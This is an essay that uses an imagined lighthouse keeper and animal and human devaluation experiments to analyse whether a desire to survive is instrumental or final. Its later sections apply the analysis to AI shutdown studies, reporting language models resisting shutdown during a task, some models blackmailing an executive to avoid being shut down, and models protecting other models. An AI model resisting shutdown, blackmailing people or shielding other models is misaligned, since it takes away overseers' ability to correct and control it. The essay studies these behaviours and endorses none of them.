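A fisherman watching a lighthouse keeper through a telescope may only want to predict what she will do. Whether she has a desire to survive, a plan to survive, or only her concern for the lamp, the prediction is the same as long as her beliefs are up to date and she has them all in mind. The predictions can differ when something changes and she is slow to take it in. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have put rats, mice and people in roughly that position by removing the reason for an action and seeing whether they stop doing it.

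### An ideally coherent keeper

Suppose a storm has loosened a shutter outside the lamp room. If the keeper leaves it, she will be safe, but the lamp will have only a 0.7 chance of burning until spring. If she goes outside to fasten it, she has a 0.05 chance of falling to her death, in which case the lamp is sure to go out. If she gets back alive, the lamp will have a 0.9 chance. Fastening the shutter therefore gives the lamp a 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 chance of burning until spring.

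On the reductive view, her choice depends only on her desire for the lamp to burn and her beliefs about what would help keep it burning. If the lamp's burning is worth 100 to her, going out is worth 85.5 and staying in is worth 70, so she goes out.

On the separate-state view, she also has a desire to survive. If that desire is up to date, its strength equals what her survival would add to the lamp's prospects, which is 90 with the shutter fastened and 70 with it loose. Going out gives her a 0.95 chance of survival worth 90, and staying in guarantees survival worth 70, so the totals are again 85.5 and 70. She can decide by either desire, as long as she doesn't add the two together, which would count the lamp twice.

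On the planning account, she may have decided in October never to go onto the gallery in a wind. But a loose shutter is a good reason to reconsider, and if reconsidering has no downside, she will do so and go out. A plan makes a difference when two options are equally good, because a planner picks one and keeps to it. Even then, the other accounts predict only that she will take one of the two, so neither choice would contradict them.

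A keeper who also loved life for its own sake could choose differently without making any mistake. Going out would improve the lamp's prospects by 15.5 but carry a 0.05 chance of losing whatever she valued in being alive. She would stay in if being alive were worth more than 310 to her, or about three times as much as the lamp. So to predict what a flawless agent will do, we need to know whether survival is one of its final desires, but not which account of derived desires is correct.

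### Four tests

Suppose there is only one good rope on the rock. The keeper ties it round her waist whenever she crosses the outer steps, although it could secure a drum of spare oil that the waves might carry off. While the lamp depends on her, her own safety comes first. Then an equally good assistant arrives, and keeping the lamp lit depends more on the drum than on her. If she is coherent and values her survival only for the sake of the lamp, she moves the rope to the drum. A keeper who loves life may keep it for herself. So may a keeper whose separate desire to survive hasn't yet adjusted to the assistant's arrival, or one still following the plan she made when she was alone. On the reductive view, if she still ties the rope round her waist, something other than a derived wish to survive must explain it.

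Suppose that winter ends and the lamp has burned every night, so nothing can help or harm her goal any more. On the way home, her boat springs a leak. A keeper who loves life will bail, but a coherent keeper who wanted only the lamp has no reason either way. Even if the desire she derived from that goal outlasted its purpose, it was a desire to survive the winter, and it has been satisfied. A plan to live until spring would also be complete. She would bail only if, during her months on the rock, she had come to store the thought without its date, as "I must stay alive".

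A derived desire to survive and a final one conflict most when the keeper's death would serve the lamp better than her life. In the earlier case of the sturdier mechanism on the gallery, starting it would kill her and give the lamp a 0.95 chance, while staying in would give it 0.9. A coherent keeper who cares only about the lamp goes out, but she would stay in if she also valued being alive at more than 5, only a twentieth of the lamp's value. A keeper who cares only about the lamp might also stay in if she relied on an out-of-date desire to survive or an old plan to keep off the gallery.

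Finally, suppose the keeper loses the belief that the lamp depends on her during a fever, but still has the thought that she must live until spring. Then her water goes bad. On the separate-state view, she may still want to live, and so melt snow to drink. On the planning account, she may still have the intention after forgetting the reason for it, just as someone who finds "ring the bank" in her diary may ring the bank before she remembers why. On the reductive view, she can keep the wish only if the belief is still there but hard to bring to mind, or if some vaguer belief about what she needs has replaced it. In this test, unlike the others, she need not be irrational to keep the wish, because forgetting a reason isn't incoherent and it is often sensible to trust a conclusion one remembers reaching.

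The table gives the predictions for a keeper whose only final desire is for the lamp to burn, except in the last column, where she also wants to survive for its own sake.

| What happens | Coherent keeper, on all three accounts | Reductive view, once her beliefs have changed | Separate desire left over | Plan not yet reconsidered | Final desire to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good replacement arrives | Ropes the drum | Ropes the drum, habit aside | May rope herself until reminded | May rope herself until she reconsiders | Ropes herself, if the desire is strong enough |
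| Winter ends and her boat leaks | Has no reason to bail | Has no reason to bail | Bails only if the wish has lost its date | Bails only if the plan has lost its date | Bails |
| Her death would serve the lamp better | Goes out | Goes out, habit aside | May stay in until reminded | May stay in until she reconsiders | Stays in, if living is worth more than 5 |
| She forgets why she must survive | Doesn't arise, since she has every belief in view | Has no reason to melt snow | Melts snow | Melts snow | Melts snow |

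### Whether habit can explain the difference

A final desire to survive changes what even a flawless keeper does, and reminding her about the lamp would not remove that difference. The other differences in the table depend on something she has failed to revise or remember. On the reductive view, she can be slow to change a belief or apply it, as she could when the relief crew arrived, but a derived desire cannot outlast the belief it depends on.

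Someone who holds the reductive view can still accept that people keep taking precautions they no longer need. If the keeper has tied the rope round her waist every morning for three months, she may do it again out of habit the morning after the assistant arrives, without wanting anything from it. This explanation is consistent with the reductive view, which says what an instrumental desire is and doesn't imply that desires explain everything people do.

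But habits and desires should lead to different behaviour. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If he drinks it because he wants to get drunk, he will accept another drink that has the same effect. If he drinks it out of habit, his drinking depends more on the setting than on whether he wants to get drunk. Habit could explain why the keeper ties the same rope at the same steps, but not why she plaits a new one from sailcloth when she finds the rope frayed.

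A defender of the reductive view might instead say that the keeper may ask whether the frayed rope is safe only out of habit. But suppose this habit leads her to notice new dangers, choose among new remedies and drop the ones that fail. It then produces nearly all the behaviour that made us say she wanted to survive, and "habit" seems to be another name for a stray desire. An experiment could usefully test whether people who have lost the original end only repeat the old means or also look for new ones.

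### Rats, levers and spoiled food

The standard experiment on this subject is outcome devaluation. Experimenters train an animal to perform an action for a reward, then make the reward less attractive. They then let the animal perform the action again but withhold the reward, so the animal can't discover the change by tasting it. If the animal performs the action less than before, it must be relying on what it already knows about the action's result and how much it now wants that result.

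In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another regardless of what they did. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest an equally strong aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, since both groups had an aversion to one of the foods. If rats have anything like instrumental desires, the desire to press weakened along with the desire for the food.

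Adams later found that extensive training could remove this effect, so that rats kept pressing for food they had come to dislike. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. On the main schedule, which made a reward available every 30 seconds on average, some mice trained for two days and others for seven. Each mouse then drank its fill of one flavour before a ten-minute test without rewards. Mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different one, while mice with seven days of training pressed about equally in both cases. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021) also reports that mice cut their pressing for a devalued reward only after brief training.

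But the amount of training doesn't fully explain whether an animal responds to devaluation. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats pressed less for devalued food after 16 training sessions, but not after two or eight. Rats that are insensitive after two sessions can hardly be acting from a long-established habit. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes rats that responded to devaluation when rewards became available every 90 seconds on average, but not every 15 seconds. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that researchers have sometimes failed to reproduce the effect of overtraining in animals.

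### The same experiment with people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) describes a human version. Hungry volunteers pressed keys to earn chocolates and corn chips, and an abstract picture on the screen showed which snack was available. Sixteen people trained for two eight-minute sessions in one day, and another 15 trained for twelve sessions over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the keys for three minutes, during which no snacks came. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for both.

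de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried to produce an effect of this kind five times and failed each time, as they report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Two of the attempts followed the 2009 procedure closely, though without a brain scanner. In New York, 33 people trained for one day and pressed about 1,900 times on average, while 31 trained for three days and pressed about 8,600 times. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups shifted towards the other. The shift was 0.66 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the three-day group, so the extra practice did not make people less responsive. The data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference to the shift as if it did. The other replication, with 51 people in Amsterdam, also failed.

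Another of their experiments is closer to the keeper's situation because it concerned self-protection. At Cambridge, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Extra practice did not make the students more likely to keep protecting the safe wrist.

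*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also looked for an effect of longer training and found none. Most people in both training groups didn't adjust their pressing, and both teams concluded that a single day of training had been enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. The participants didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been saving it for later or trying to get a good score.

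To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which stood for money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing, and most of the other 36 adjusted theirs a little. Those 71 included 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days, but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training built up a habit.

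People who still rated the devalued picture relatively favourably also changed their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlations in the two earlier teams' data were 0.20 and 0.28. These are modest, so still wanting the reward probably explains only some of the persistence. But they are a reason not to infer that someone has lost an end just because an experimenter tried to remove it.

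More recent work has mostly failed to find habits when people have time to think. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely, then less likely. People with three days of training reduced their pressing just as much as those with less practice. But in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses, and those who had overtrained one set were more biased towards it than moderately trained people when they answered within about half a second to a second. Most of that difference was gone when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. A keeper might reach for the bar as soon as the door bangs, then stop herself two seconds later.

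Three days of laboratory training may also be too few to form a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports more success, and argues that most laboratory training is too short and too concentrated, since everyday habits form over weeks or months. The keeper has practiced all winter, so the laboratory failures are not strong evidence that she would have no habits of self-protection.

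### What keeps the lever moving

When an animal or a person keeps pressing after the reward has lost its value, a stray desire to press would explain it. But they might also have come to value pressing for its own sake, or they might be pressing out of habit, with no desire at all.

The rodent evidence mostly supports habit as the explanation. Manusky and colleagues gave their mice another test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to habits, overtrained mice again responded to devaluation. They had evidently kept the ability to adjust their pressing to what they wanted, but something else had been overriding it.

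*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that moving an animal to a new context can also bring back goal-directed control, as can unexpected rewards. This is easier to explain if the old surroundings were triggering the action, because a desire to press the lever should go with the animal into the new box. Still, the striatum may have been storing a stray desire that depended on the context. These experiments can't exclude that, because they didn't give the animals an unfamiliar way to press the lever.

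Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, argued in 1937 that adult motives often become independent of the needs they grew out of. He called this functional autonomy. One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea, although he may have first come to love it while earning a living. Another was a craftsman who still works carefully although his income no longer depends on it. If Allport was right, the keeper could come to love life after months of guarding hers for the sake of the lamp.

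Allport's cases don't show that stray instrumental desires exist. A stray desire should disappear once the person sees that it no longer serves a purpose, but the sailor would still long for the sea if you reminded him that he no longer needs the wages. That suggests he has a new final desire, or an instrumental desire now based on something else, such as a wish for the company he had on board. The distinction affects what we should predict about the keeper. A stray desire might lead her to keep the rope for an afternoon, whereas a new love of life would permanently change her answers to all four tests.

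None of this research has clearly detected a stray instrumental desire, so Cox could still say that nobody has observed one. But devaluation experiments are poorly suited to detecting one. The experimenters announce that gold now costs money, or give people a bowl of corn chips, shortly before testing them. This is much like reminding someone of the reason for a desire, which should get rid of a stray one. In Gregory's CoffeeWorld example, by contrast, the man hears that the coffee is awful without thinking about his plans.

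A better experiment would separate the news that tokens have lost their use from the test of whether people still want them. People could collect tokens that they exchange for sweets, and later learn, during an unrelated task, that the exchange has closed. The experimenters could then offer them an unfamiliar way to collect tokens. A habit wouldn't lead anyone to take up the offer. A stray desire for tokens might, but it should vanish as soon as someone mentioned the exchange. Anyone who carried on after that, and had no other use for the tokens, would seem to have come to like collecting them.

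### Whether thwarting the wish harms her

The difference between a derived and a final wish to survive may also affect how bad it would be for the keeper to die, even if it never affects what she does. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett 2025) explains that, according to the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. Many versions of the theory count only final desires. Suppose a man wants an umbrella only to stay dry, and somebody steals it. If it doesn't rain, he hasn't lost anything he cared about for its own sake. If it rains, getting wet is bad for him, and counting the missing umbrella as a further harm would count the same harm twice.

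On such a theory, thwarting the keeper's derived wish to survive does not in itself harm her. If she dies and the lamp goes out, her death is bad for her only because the lamp went out. If an equally good assistant keeps it burning, her death does not harm her, even though she may have guarded her life all winter. A keeper who behaved the same way but also loved life would be harmed in both cases.

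Even keeping the lamp lit may not count towards the keeper's welfare. Barrett discusses Derek Parfit's example of a passenger who meets a stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger's illness cured. The cure hardly seems to make the passenger's own life go better, especially if she never hears about it. Barrett proposes that something is good for me only to the extent that I desire it for *my own* sake. The keeper wants to live as a means to keeping the lamp lit, which is different from wanting to live for her own sake, and she wants the lamp lit for nobody's sake in particular. On this proposal, neither desire has any bearing on how well her life goes.

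Another proposal, which Barrett attributes to Mark Overvold, counts a desire only if what the person wants could not possibly happen unless she existed at the time. The wish to survive passes that test, since nobody can survive without existing, but the wish for the lamp to burn fails it. If the theory also requires the desire to be final, it excludes the wish to survive too, and the keeper again has no desire that counts.

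Many people will take this as an objection to desire theories, because it seems bad for a healthy woman to die, whatever she wants. Someone who thinks pleasure or friendship is good for people regardless of their desires can say that death would deprive her of those things. A defender of desire theories can reply that we formed our intuitions by thinking about people who love life, and that the keeper is unlike them.

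It also doesn't follow that a rescuer would have no reason to save the keeper. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* describes a view on which reasons come from what is valuable, and a thing can be valuable without being good for anyone. On that view, a rescuer could have a reason to save the keeper simply because it would be good if she lived. Heathwood argues that this view is compatible with a desire theory of welfare.

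If Allport's process gave the keeper a love of life at some point during the winter, a desire theory implies that her death would then become bad for her in a new way. She and the fisherman might both fail to notice the change, because she would bar the door in the next gale exactly as she had in the last.

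## What the argument shows about artificial agents

The keeper had to be imaginary because almost everyone loves life for its own sake. A machine could lack that love, and several writers have argued that it would protect itself anyway.

### From a chess robot to almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have certain "drives", including one toward self-protection. He defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's opening example, in which a robot whose only purpose is to play chess will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care, even though nobody programmed it to resist. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the robot a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome,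 based only on how many games the robot wins against good players. The robot can't win games while it is off, so actions that keep it running will usually have the highest expected score.

The chess robot's goal may be personal. If the goal is that *it* win games, its survival is part of the goal, as it is for a keeper who wants to tend the lamp herself. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) has a clearer example of an agent with an impersonal goal. That agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and doesn't care who makes them.

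Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends some way into the future has an instrumental reason to try to survive, because if it is still around then, it will often be able to make the goal more likely to be achieved. He accepts that designers could build agents that place no final value on their survival, but says that under a fairly wide range of conditions such agents would still "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival". His general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

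Bostrom uses the thesis to predict what an agent will do when we know almost nothing about its goals. Although "care instrumentally" sounds like step 4 of the argument about the keeper, in which she desires to survive, the prediction needs only step 5, that the agent will act to protect itself. Bostrom also warns against taking Omohundro's word "drive" psychologically. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their ends, but nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to file one. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score will protect itself whenever doing so raises the score, whether or not it has a separate desire to survive. On a dispositional theory of desire, it may count as wanting to survive just because it acts this way, but calling this a desire adds nothing to the prediction.

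Bostrom also notes that survival may mean something different for software, because a program that can copy itself exactly need not care whether a particular copy keeps running. For the paperclip agent, a copy with the same goal is like the keeper's equally good assistant. The agent's goal gives it a reason to want something to go on making paperclips, but this becomes a reason to want its own survival only if it believes that nothing else will do the job as well. Bostrom therefore suggests that keeping its goals unchanged is in a sense more fundamental for such an agent than staying alive.

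### Having a goal without resisting shutdown

An agent may have several final goals, and survival may serve one at the expense of another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent that also cares about human preferences could have a reason to stay on and a stronger reason to switch off. We can't tell which reason will be stronger in a given agent without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each.

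A request to shut down can also change what the agent wants to do. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but when its owner tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does. Similarly, an artificial agent might prefer to keep running unless asked to stop. The request could persuade it that continuing would do serious damage, or the agent might care about doing what people ask.

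Clark's argument is about agents that have no such doubts. Suppose an agent treats its goal as settled and sees a human override neither as evidence about the goal nor as a correction of its own mistakes. If the goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent has an incentive to prevent one. But Clark accepts that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

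Researchers have also tried to build agents that pursue a goal without trying to gain more time to pursue it. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. The researchers rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for showing no tendency to make the game longer or shorter. In Thorstad's example, pressing the button extends a game from two moves to five, which gives the agent time to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent with the new training presses it only some of the time and would press it no more often if a thousand extra coins were within reach.

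Thorstad treats this as a loss of performance, because we often want an agent to take the time to do more good. The example also shows that competent means-end reasoning need not lead to a preference for survival. But it doesn't refute the transmission principle, because these agents don't want coins in the ordinary sense. They want to do well in the time they have, and a longer game doesn't help them do so.

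### Goals chosen at random

"Almost any goal" is a claim about how common certain goals are. Gallow tests it in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose final desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow scores her actions much as Williams's formula scores propositions. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies her desires, and she chooses the action with the highest expected value. We don't know these numbers, so Gallow makes three assumptions about our uncertainty. We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, any world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by it, and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

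In a single decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. For every set of desires that favours staying on, there is an equally likely set that favours shutting down, in which each value above the average is moved the same distance below it, and vice versa. So if Sia's desires are random and she faces a one-off choice between staying on and shutting down, we should expect her to be equally likely to do either.

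Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. One is that she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with a nearly certain result could be very good or very bad by her standards, whereas the value of an action that might lead almost anywhere tends to average out. The predictable action is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small, as in Gallow's example with three actions, where Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also does not obviously favour survival, because if Sia is disruptive, the future may be less predictable with her in it.

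She is also more likely to keep her present desires. Suppose keeping them would let her choose between prizes *a* and *b*, while changing them would lead her to take *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes require her to keep her desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep them two times in three.

Finally, she is more likely to choose options that leave her more choices later. If she can take one prize now or wait and choose from four others, she'll usually wait, because the first will be her favourite only one time in five.

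This last bias, towards having more choices, can favour risking death, even though a dead agent has no choices. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible sequences of choices than the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Whether the bias protects her life therefore depends on the choices she faces.

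Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful for Sia to have and what it would be rational for her to pursue, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but becoming one would take time that Gallow would rather spend on other things. Similarly, even if survival would help an agent, we can't predict what it will do without knowing what it would give up to survive.

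This framework assigns numbers only to complete outcomes, so Sia needs no separate instrumental desires. This fits the reductive view but doesn't support it over the separate-state view, because Gallow asks only which choices would be rational, and those are the same on both views.

Gallow's results don't count against the argument about the keeper either. She cares only whether the lamp burns, so she gives the same value to two worlds that differ only in whether she is alive. Sia's desires are drawn at random, so two such worlds will almost never have exactly equal value for her, and she will almost always care about her own survival for its own sake, one way or the other. Impersonal goals like the keeper's or the paperclip agent's are vanishingly rare among all possible desires. Gallow shows that Bostrom's thesis fails as a claim about all possible goals, but the thesis could still hold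 for the kinds of goals people would give a machine.

Real agents get their goals from training, so a better question is which goals training produces. Thorstad discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led it to perform well in training. They take a goal that favours shutting down in some new situation and swap the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to a state the agent can keep returning to. The resulting goal favours staying on, provided that the agent cares enough about the distant future. If there are many states the agent can keep returning to, most of the goals it might have learned will favour staying on.

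Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. In the same way, a model that has learned to honour requests from people will probably honour a new kind of request. If so, we can't use the number of goals that fit its training to predict whether it will resist shutdown.

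### Giving final value to a means

Training could also make an agent value for its own sake something its trainers wanted only as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out. Their first example is Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices might conclude that she enjoys vegetables. It would then keep cooking them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

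To show how much harm this mistake can do, they describe an agent that moves between three states. In the common state it gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state, where it gets a reward of −1. From there it can either stay, and lose another 1 each time, or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, M, and then returns it to the common state.

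Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps to complete a round and gains 99, an average of 0.97 a step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to something good. Under the mistaken rewards, staying there earns 5 a step, while completing rounds earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and under the original rewards it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

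Marklund and colleagues prove that the mistake doesn't have to be large. They measure it by how much the agent's reward function mixes a state's value in itself with its value as a means to later states. As long as the second kind of value makes up at least some fixed share of the mixture, however small, the best policy under the mistaken reward function is the worst under the true one once M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also show that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mixture, since people often choose things for what they lead to.

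In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because the function rewarded being close to the key.

A keeper who valued her survival for its own sake could go wrong in the same way by spending the winter in the storm cellar, safe from the sea, while the lamp was out. The cases Marklund and colleagues describe differ from Allport's idea that a means can become an end, because the agent may never have valued the intermediate state as a means. Its trainers valued the state as a means, and the agent learned to value it as an end.

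The paper also applies the result to shutdown. Suppose people want a system to shut down and reward it for taking steps towards doing so. It may stay on indefinitely to keep earning rewards for almost shutting down. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. Strictly, the system values being close to shutdown, which requires staying on. To show that it valued running for its own sake, we would need to see it stay on when it could earn no such rewards.

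### Ends that come from outside

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) classifies these tendencies by where they come from, without asking whether the system has desires. Aristotle held that an oak has its ends by nature, while a bed's end, being slept on, comes from its maker. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends come from designers, training and users.

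On this account, self-preservation can arise in two ways. One is what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A house requires bricks or something like them, though nothing in the nature of bricks requires them to form a house. Likewise, a system may have to keep running to carry out a long task. Self-preservation can also arise by accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays a debt. A system's training, a user's request and the place where it runs might combine to produce self-protective behaviour that its task doesn't require.

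Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals as normal features of artificial agents, for example by assigning shorter tasks, rather than try to eliminate them like bugs. This distinction helps us decide what to change. If an agent acts to preserve itself because its task requires it to keep operating, we can change the task, but if an odd combination of circumstances produced the behaviour, changing the task may not help.

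But hypothetical necessity doesn't explain why a system would do anything to stay on. A bed has to be level to be comfortable, but a bed on a sloping floor doesn't level itself. To conclude that a system will act to keep itself running because its task requires it, we need to add that the system can detect what its task requires and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Philosophers explain this part of the keeper's story by desires, beliefs and plans. Fourie's account could fit any of their explanations, so it is more a rival way of classifying instrumental goals than a rival theory of what moves an agent.

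### Experiments on shutdown

Large language models that can use software tools have made it possible to test what artificial agents do when someone is about to turn them off. In the best-known study, by the independent lab Palisade Research, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

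The rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the user's instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, it fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models to comply even if it interrupted their work lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and saying that this took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%. Thorstad adds that the high rates in the original version are not very surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that stopping would do more than interrupt it.

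Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were unsure which instruction to put first. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter standard on which even looking around before complying counted as a failure. In 1,000 runs of each version, they found:

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown was coming, with no advance instruction about it | 7% |
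| It had advance instructions to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown would come only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Whenever the model with advance instructions did not comply, it had written in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its work. o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in every run of the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

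These results count against the models having a strong final desire to keep running. A keeper who loved life would still bail out her boat after winter ended, but the models shut down without resistance once they had finished their work. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival. A model could have one and still put instructions first, just as a person who loves life might obey a dangerous order.

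People who accept these results can still disagree about what they mean for Bostrom's thesis. In the discussion below the Google DeepMind post, one of the researchers distinguishes a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt a particular task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training might produce. The researcher thinks the narrow kind explains everything the researchers saw. A critic replies that reasoning from a particular task to staying on is just what Bostrom predicted, and that models will apply this reasoning more widely as their tasks get longer and they think more carefully. The critic is right that a tendency tied to each task is enough for the thesis. But unlike a final desire to survive, that tendency would disappear when the task ended.

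### Role-play, training and concern for other models

In another experiment, Anthropic researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Several models tried to blackmail an executive after learning that he planned to shut them down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this was self-preservation. Models sometimes reasoned about their value to the company rather than their own interests, and the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve their goal. The review concludes that the evidence so far isn't enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios themselves.

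A model might also be playing a part. Models learn from stories about machines that refuse to die, and a dramatic scenario could prompt a model to continue one. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the cases where it failed to comply. This rose to 89% of failures when it had been told in advance to allow a shutdown. Those runs look more like attempts to solve a puzzle than attempts to survive. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. This is some evidence that Claude wasn't just producing the behavior testers seemed to want, though a model can continue a story without identifying it as one.

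Training can also instil self-protective behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two models. One was trained on answers that presented its continued operation as worth preserving. The other was trained on answers that recommended continuing for practical reasons but expressed no first-person stake. The first showed the strongest self-preserving behaviour in conversation. Acting as a university help desk, it kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, although the user had asked only for a short note. It neither refused nor deceived anyone. Both sets of answers gave practical reasons for continuing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have learned the behaviour without any reasons.

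Training can also reduce such behaviour. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that later models were at or near zero. This shows that the behaviour depends on training, but not whether it comes from a desire, a habit or a role, since training could shape any of these.

Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behaviour. The researchers suggest that models may be copying the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. A desire about oneself, whether derived or final, wouldn't explain this by itself. A model might protect another because its task depended on it, as the fisherman might protect the keeper for the sake of the lamp. If its task didn't depend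 on the other model, a learned pattern or a concern for others would be a better explanation.

### What would separate the explanations

In the shutdown tests, the evidence favours the explanation that models resisted in order to finish their tasks. They resisted when stopping would interrupt their work, and complied when the work was done or when they knew that stopping mattered more. A final desire to survive explains this less well, and a fixed disposition to avoid shutdown would not normally disappear when the task was finished. The models' goal of finishing a task presumably came from a tendency they acquired in training, but their resistance still depends on what they believe about shutdown. In the blackmail scenarios, role-play and trained patterns remain serious alternative explanations.

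Even when the task explains why the model resists, the model need not desire to survive, just as the keeper can stay off the gallery without that desire.

According to Chin, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again, which the task explanation doesn't account for well. If only finishing the maths mattered, a temporary shutdown would be as bad as a permanent one, unless the model expected to resume its work later. Perhaps the models had a weak concern for their own survival, or perhaps the more dramatic wording prompted them to follow a familiar story.

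We can't decide between the explanations just by making the goal seem more important. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers added a sentence to the end of each scenario that stressed the model's task, its own value or its long-term interests. Each addition made every model tested more likely to choose a risky option. We would expect the sentence about the task to have this effect if the desire to keep running derived from the task, and the sentence about the model's own value to have it if the desire were final. But a model playing a part could respond to all three sentences, because each also indicates what sort of character to play.

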